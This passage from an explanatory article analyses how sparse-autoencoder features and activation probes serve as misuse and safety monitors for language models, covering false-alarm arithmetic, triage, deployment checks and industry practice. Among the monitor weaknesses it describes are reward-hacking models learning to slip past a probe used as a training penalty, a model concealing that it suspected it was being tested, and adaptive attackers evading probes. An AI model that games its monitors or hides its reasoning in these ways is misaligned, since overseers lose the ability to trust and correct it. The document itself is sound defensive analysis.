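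More than half of the second score comes from a feature that did not fire. The method therefore does not depend on any particular feature responding to the danger, because the absence of normal features also counts as evidence. It would usually leave a feature for nerve agents out of the score, since such a feature rarely fires on safe text. The SAE was also trained only on safe examples. A miss by one danger feature therefore hardly matters here, though it could make a single-feature alarm fail.

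The researchers tested the method on harmful requests, toxic language and HarmBench attacks. The averages below are for the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of unsafe responses each method catches when it wrongly flags 5% of safe ones.

| Method | What it reads | AUROC | Unsafe responses caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cluster method (CVDD) | Raw activations | 0.692 | 38% |
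| The same method moved to SAE features | SAE features | 0.806 | – |
| Most frequent features, as described above | SAE features | 0.904 | 47% |
| Features and SAE adjusted for each cluster | SAE features | 0.909 | 62% |
| Distance from the overall average, scaled by normal variation | Raw activations | 0.893 | 48% |
| Gaussian mixture | Raw activations | 0.903 | 61% |
| Linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples | Raw activations | 0.986 | 94% |

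Moving the existing method from raw activations to SAE features raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806. The SAE also replaced that method's own training step, so the new space may not account for the whole gain. Restricting the score to frequent features helped mostly on the two largest models, where it added 0.119 and 0.090. On the other three, it changed the result by at most 0.010.

SAE features improve this method, but good results don't require an SAE. A Gaussian mixture, which describes the safe activations as several overlapping clouds of points, did almost as well on raw activations. The new method is based on the theory that safe examples near one another share a small set of active features. Choosing the most frequent features separately for each cluster seems the most direct use of that idea, but it lowered the AUROC to 0.790.

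These results don't contradict those of Kantamneni and colleagues, who had labelled examples of both classes and could train a linear probe to separate them. The detectors here had only safe examples to learn from, which aren't enough to train such a probe, so they had no linear probe to compete with. In the table, a linear probe trained with labels caught 94% of unsafe responses, while the best method without labels caught 62% at the same rate of false alarms.

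A detector of unusual behaviour also flags harmless behaviour that it hasn't seen before. Chen and colleagues added two new kinds of harmless text, common-sense tests and ordinary requests for help. Across six models, the AUROC of the simpler method fell to between 0.265 and 0.750. On four of the models, the detector did about as well as guessing, or worse, when tested on the new harmless text and the unsafe responses together. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe text, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new harmless text.

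The clusters offer a way to correct this. Unsafe responses mostly fell into a few clusters and the new harmless ones into a few others, with no overlap between the clusters that held half of each group. The researchers could therefore adjust the score separately for each cluster:

g(x) = a_c s(x) + b_c

They estimated a_c and b_c from labelled examples, drawing on the overall pattern for clusters with too few. With labels for 1% of the unsafe and new harmless examples, the two new methods' AUROC rose to between 0.962 and 0.990. The method that adjusts the SAE for each cluster then scored 0.006 to 0.023 higher than the supervised linear probe on all six models.

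The one per cent correction used roughly 3,000 of the unsafe set's 314,000 or so examples per model. That is not far short of the 4,046 examples Smith and colleagues used to train a nearly perfect probe. A developer with that many labels should also retrain the linear probe on the new harmless text before concluding that features are better. The smallest correction is more relevant to a new danger, because it used only about ten labelled examples of each kind. With those, the simpler method still reached an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.89.

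Chen and colleagues advise against replacing supervised monitors with such a detector. If it flags too much harmless text, an operator may raise the threshold to stop the false alarms, and the detector would then miss more of the dangerous responses. The detector could instead run beside a linear probe and send unusual responses to a reviewer, whose decisions would supply the first labelled examples of a new attack.

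## What error rates a monitor can tolerate

The tolerable error rate depends on how rare the harm is, what happens after an alarm and whether another safeguard would catch a miss. Missing one harmful request in ten may be acceptable for a detector that selects conversations for human review, but that rate would be far too high if a developer cited the absence of alarms as proof that a model is safe.

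### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose a monitor reads a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. It relies on one feature that fires on 90% of harmful conversations (its recall) and 0.1% of harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). The monitor catches 90 harmful conversations, misses 10 and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

If r is the recall, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of conversations that are harmful, the share of alarms that are real is

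rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

This share is usually called precision, though Anthropic calls it specificity. It depends heavily on π, so the same feature would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations.

| Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
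| 99% | 0.1% | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |

Better recall hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, but cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to almost half. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, the alarms in the first row take about 90 hours to review and those in the last row about 840.

A published false-alarm rate means little without a description of the harmless text it was measured on. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads the activations of Reflection AI's Beam model at every token. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor in the example would raise 50,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm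 in 500 would be real. But the harmless conversations were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower. The 93.1% figure may also overstate recall, because a language model labelled the passages and left out those it could not clearly classify.

### Adding a second feature or a second chance

A developer could watch two features, each with a recall of 70%, and raise an alarm if either fires. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of harmful conversations, and the pair catches 91%. If they miss the same conversations, the pair still catches only 70%. For two features with the same miss rate m, whose misses have a correlation of ρ,

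P(both miss) = m² + ρm(1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, the pair catches about 80%.

Using two features can double the false alarms. If each raises 1,000 and they fire on different harmless conversations, the pair raises 2,000. In the worst case, both features also miss the same conversations, so the second catches nothing new and the share of alarms that are real falls from 6.5% to 3.4%. This could happen if both features fail on the same unfamiliar language but respond to different harmless topics.

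Requiring both features to fire reduces false alarms but misses more harmful conversations. If their errors were independent, the pair would catch 49 harmful conversations and raise about one false alarm. Real features probably share some errors. For example, features for toxic substances and for laboratory equipment might both fire on an ordinary chemistry lesson.

If a harmful conversation contains five harmful requests and a feature has a 50% chance of catching each one, it catches at least one in 97% of such conversations, provided the misses are independent. Absorption breaks this assumption, because the general feature misses the absorbed cases every time. If the feature catches every request on half of the topics and none on the other half, its average recall is still 50%, but five requests about one topic give it no better chance than one request. If its recall is 80% on half of the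 topics and 20% on the other half, and misses within a topic are independent, five requests about one topic raise the share of conversations caught to about 84%.

More text also gives a monitor more chances to be wrong. If a monitor falsely flags 0.1% of harmless messages, it will falsely flag about 0.5% of harmless five-message conversations, or 5,000 in a million. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested cyberattack-detection probes on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe that used the highest scores anywhere in the text flagged 82% of these prompts, compared with 1.1% of short harmless ones. A linear probe that averaged over the whole text flagged only 0.5% of the long harmless prompts, but it missed 99% of the attacks placed inside long prompts.

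A compromise is to keep a running average of the scores and use its peak. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, use

A_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 A_(t−1)

where s_t is the probe's score on token t. One stray token with a score of 1 among zeros produces a peak of 0.5, while three in a row produce 0.875. In the Gemini tests, a probe of this kind missed only 2% of the long attacks but still flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes weighted averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest, and it had error rates of 3% and 1.2%. An alarm that sounds whenever an SAE feature fires anywhere in a conversation also depends on the most extreme token, so a developer should measure its false alarms on long conversations as well as short ones.

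### Why silence is weaker evidence than firing

If a feature has recall r and false-alarm rate f, the odds that a conversation is harmful are multiplied by r/f when the feature fires and by (1 − r)/(1 − f) when it doesn't. For the feature with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, firing multiplies the odds by 900, but not firing divides them by only about ten.

When the feature stays silent, the chance of harm in the example falls from one in 10,000 to about one in 100,000. The result is so low partly because harm was already rare. The limits of silence are clearer when there is already reason for suspicion. If other evidence gives an account a 50% chance of being harmful, silence lowers that to 9%, or to 33% if the feature's recall is only 50%. Firing raises it to at least 99.8% at either recall.

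These figures use average recall, but recall may be lower for some kinds of request. If one-tenth of harmful requests concern nerve agents and the feature never fires on them, it can still have 90% recall overall. In that case, the feature not firing is no evidence that a chemistry conversation is free of nerve-agent requests. A feature may also fail to fire on harmful text because the script is unfamiliar, the model has changed or the feature's label is broader than what it detects. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) found that SAE features are fragile under deliberate manipulation, so a feature not firing is even weaker evidence when someone is trying to evade the monitor.

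### How much a miss matters in different uses

An alarm can trigger human review or an automatic safeguard. Acting on it is worthwhile when the chance p that it is real satisfies

p > A / (A + M)

where A is the cost of acting on a harmless conversation and M is the benefit of acting on a harmful one. If an unnecessary review costs a hundredth of what a successful one is worth, review is justified above a probability of about 1%. If wrongly blocking a user costs a fifth of what a correct block is worth, blocking needs about 17%. An alarm with an 8% chance of being real would therefore justify a review but not a block.

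Triage, or choosing what to review, can tolerate many misses if other safeguards are in place. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic has used since June 2026. Instead of using a probe, it adds a short instruction after each response, telling Claude to assess the safety of the conversation and give it a priority for human review. On Claude Fable 5, it flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Missing about a fifth of the cases is tolerable here because the monitor is an extra layer, and it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not. The true miss rate could be higher, since the comparison doesn't count harmful conversations that the stronger classifier also misses.

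A monitor used for triage can tolerate fewer misses when nothing else examines the conversations it doesn't forward. Suppose a cheap detector forwards 5% of conversations to a language model, including 99 of the 100 harmful ones. If the language model has the error rates from the first example and its errors are independent of the detector's, it catches 89 harmful conversations and raises about 50 false alarms. If the detector were instead an SAE feature with 70% recall, the whole system could catch at most 70 harmful conversations.

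Cunningham and colleagues found that screening prompts with a probe before a stronger classifier could cut the computation needed to detect requests about biological weapons more than tenfold, without significantly reducing performance. Sometimes the two stages together did slightly better than the stronger classifier alone. The researchers attribute this to uncorrelated errors, because the probe removed many harmless prompts that the stronger classifier would have flagged. They warn that the benefit might disappear if attackers could reliably get past the probe.

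Blocking requires fewer false alarms, because each one affects a user directly. To set their threshold, Kramár and colleagues give the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. One percentage point of false alarms therefore counts as much as ten points of misses. In the million-conversation example, those are about 10,000 false alarms and ten missed attacks, so one missed attack still counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

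The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short harmless coding prompts and missed 9% of short attacks. If only 100 conversations in a million were attacks, about 1% of its alarms would be real, which is too few to justify blocking what it flags. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a system that uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends the remaining prompts to a language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling 8% of the prompts, the combination had a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty was considerable. An SAE feature is harder to use this way because its activation is zero both when its concept is clearly absent and when the score falls just short of the threshold. To find the uncertain cases, the developer would need the score before the activation rule is applied.

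A training run can tolerate more misses if the unwanted behaviour is frequent. Suppose a model cheats in 1,000 of 100,000 training episodes. A feature with 50% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would flag about 500 of these and 99 honest ones, more than enough to reveal the problem. The developer can also estimate the true share of cheating from the share q of episodes that the feature flags:

estimated share = (q − f) / (r − f)

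Here q is about 0.6%, and the formula correctly gives 1%. But training changes the model, and if the feature's recall fell unnoticed to 25%, the estimate would drop to 0.5%. The developer might conclude that cheating had halved when it had not changed. A single act of sabotage is a different case, because the monitor would have only one chance to detect it.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (scoring well by cheating on a task) and describes probes that detect it. If a developer also used such a probe to penalise the model during training, the model could learn to cheat in ways the probe misses.

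Claiming that a model is safe leaves the least room for misses, because the claim rests on silence. If a feature with recall r never fires in N independent tests, the 95% upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs is roughly

3 / (rN)

With 10,000 tests and 90% recall, this limit is about one in 3,000, so a million conversations could still contain more than 300 cases. With 50% recall, they could contain 600. If the feature never fires on some kind of behaviour, the tests set no limit on how common that behaviour is. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a mathematical guarantee for the SAE as a whole, but it concerns a model's average prediction loss and not the reliability of any feature, so it doesn't provide a limit either.

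### An audit that advises against acting on raw features

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) advises developers never to trigger an automated action directly from whether an SAE feature fires. It recommends using features only to select cases for closer review, alongside filters on the model's output. In support, it reports that up to 77% of features that seem to match a concept never fire when the concept is present.

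The figure comes from a toy model that has only eight dimensions for 32 artificial concepts. It represents 22 of them well and drops the other ten. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 features on the model's activations and matched each concept to the feature with the most similar decoder direction, then presented each concept alone 500 times and checked whether the matched feature fired.

In a good SAE with k = 4, two of the 22 matched features never fired. Bal deliberately degraded another SAE by setting k to 13, and 17 of its 22 matched features (77%) never fired. Inputs in this toy model contain fewer than two concepts on average, so 13 active features is far too many.

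The abstract describes the 77% as a share of features that passed a standard similarity test, a cosine of at least 0.90 with the concept's direction. The paper's other results contradict this. In the original runs, only about 11% of concepts, or two or three of the 22, had a match that good at k = 13. Bal names only one of the 17 silent features as having passed. Most of the 17 were the nearest available features, and a developer would have had little reason to trust them.

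A rerun of the same configuration with stricter control of the computation did not reproduce the 77%. This time 18 concepts had a match that passed, and three of those features (17%) never fired. The good SAE again had two matches out of 22 that never fired. Bal regards the qualitative finding as having survived, and it did in that some very close matches still never fired.

All five silent features in the rerun had the same cause. The toy model had stored some concepts in pairs that point in opposite directions along one line. The SAE learned one feature for each line, and that feature fired on only one of the two concepts. Bal's matching ignored the sign of the similarity, so it counted the feature as a match for both. Setting the feature to a negative value still changed the output for the concept it never fired on, so a feature can be useful for editing a model's behaviour even if it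 is useless for detecting it.

A developer who chooses a feature by reading the texts on which it fires would not make this mistake. It is more likely when someone chooses a feature by its direction alone, for example to replace a monitored feature after training a new SAE. Keeping the sign and running a few known examples through the SAE would reveal the problem with little effort.

Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 hand-written concepts, using eight prompts that contained each concept. Only seven concepts matched a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, a lower threshold than before, and one of those seven features never fired. That result is compatible with a true rate of non-firing features from below 1% to nearly 58%. Eight prompts are also too few to show that a feature never fires, because a feature with 30% recall would fail to fire on all eight about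 6% of the time.

The advice is much sounder than the figure. When harm is rare, most firings of even a fairly good feature are false alarms, and a feature not firing is weak evidence that harm is absent. But "never" is probably too strict for mild actions. If a developer has measured a feature's errors on realistic traffic, using it to trigger an extra automatic check seems reasonable.

### Checks before use

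A developer should first measure recall separately for each kind of danger, using labelled cases that were not used to choose the feature. Kramár and colleagues' results for their selected probe show how far individual results can differ from their average. The language model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was prompted to classify the text.

| Kind of text | Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
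|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long coding prompts | Flagged | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions | Flagged | 7% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations | Flagged | 11% | 20% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks | Missed | 3% | 6% |
| Attacks over several turns | Missed | 26% | 14% |
| Published jailbreaks | Missed | 2% | 9% |
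| Automated red-team attacks | Missed | 42% | 21% |

The probe's five miss rates average 17% but range from 2% to 42%. The researchers chose its threshold using only short attacks and short harmless prompts, so the 9% miss rate on short attacks would have been a poor predictor of the others.

A developer needs enough test examples of each kind of danger to measure a feature's recall. If the feature fires on 29 independent examples without a miss, the developer can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 90%. Showing at least 99% recall with the same confidence takes about 300 examples without a miss. These numbers hold only if the examples represent what real users will write, which is harder to ensure than collecting enough of them.

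The next step is to set the threshold using harmless traffic. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless conversations would produce about one false alarm, which is too few to estimate the rate. Estimating it to within about a fifth takes roughly 100 false alarms, which requires about 100,000 conversations. These should include the long conversations and unusual but legitimate topics that the monitor will process in use.

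AUROC is a poor guide to the right threshold, because false-alarm rates below 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the range it covers. Cunningham and colleagues use a version that covers false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A developer who knows what false-alarm rate reviewers can handle can more simply compare monitors' recall at that rate.

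The developer should then train a linear probe on the same labelled cases and compare it with the SAE feature at the same false-alarm rate. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, advises researchers to try simple methods such as probing first and to add complexity only when those fail. The probe must be a good one. The basic linear probe in the Gemini tests missed 70% of published jailbreaks and almost all long attacks, so beating it would be little evidence in favour of an SAE feature.

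Finally, the developer should repeat the tests after every update to the language model or the SAE and compare the old and new results text by text, because the average could stay the same even if the monitor missed ten more texts about nerve agents and caught ten more about fraud. Bal also recommends recording the exact versions of the model and SAE that the test results apply to. The threshold needs checking as well, and the tests are worth repeating when the product reaches new users or languages, even if the model stays the same.

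### What companies run

Companies already monitor their models' internal activations, but mostly not by watching single SAE features. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

Google has deployed probes that detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini, drawing on experiments by Kramár and colleagues. These probes are classifiers trained on raw activations. The error rates in the table come from test sets and may differ on live traffic. The researchers also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

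In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic studied using probes to detect requests about biological weapons. The main appeal was low cost. A separate classifier could add about 25% to the cost of running the model, while a probe adds almost nothing because it reuses activations the model has already computed. The researchers had not tested the probes against people trying to defeat them, and they said this was necessary before anyone relied on the results.

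By December 2026, Anthropic had shifted its emphasis towards tools that describe activations in words. Lindsey reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder. One language model turns an activation vector into a text description, and a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description. Like an SAE, the method needs no labelled concepts, but a reviewer reads sentences instead of a list of features. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

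Goodfire built a personal-data detector for Rakuten that uses SAE features in production, although it is an SAE probe rather than an alarm on one raw feature. The account of its success comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in it. Personal data is also an easier target than a rare attack. If one message in 20 contained personal data, a detector with 90% recall and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would be right in about 98% of its alarms. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, it would be right in only 8% if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful.
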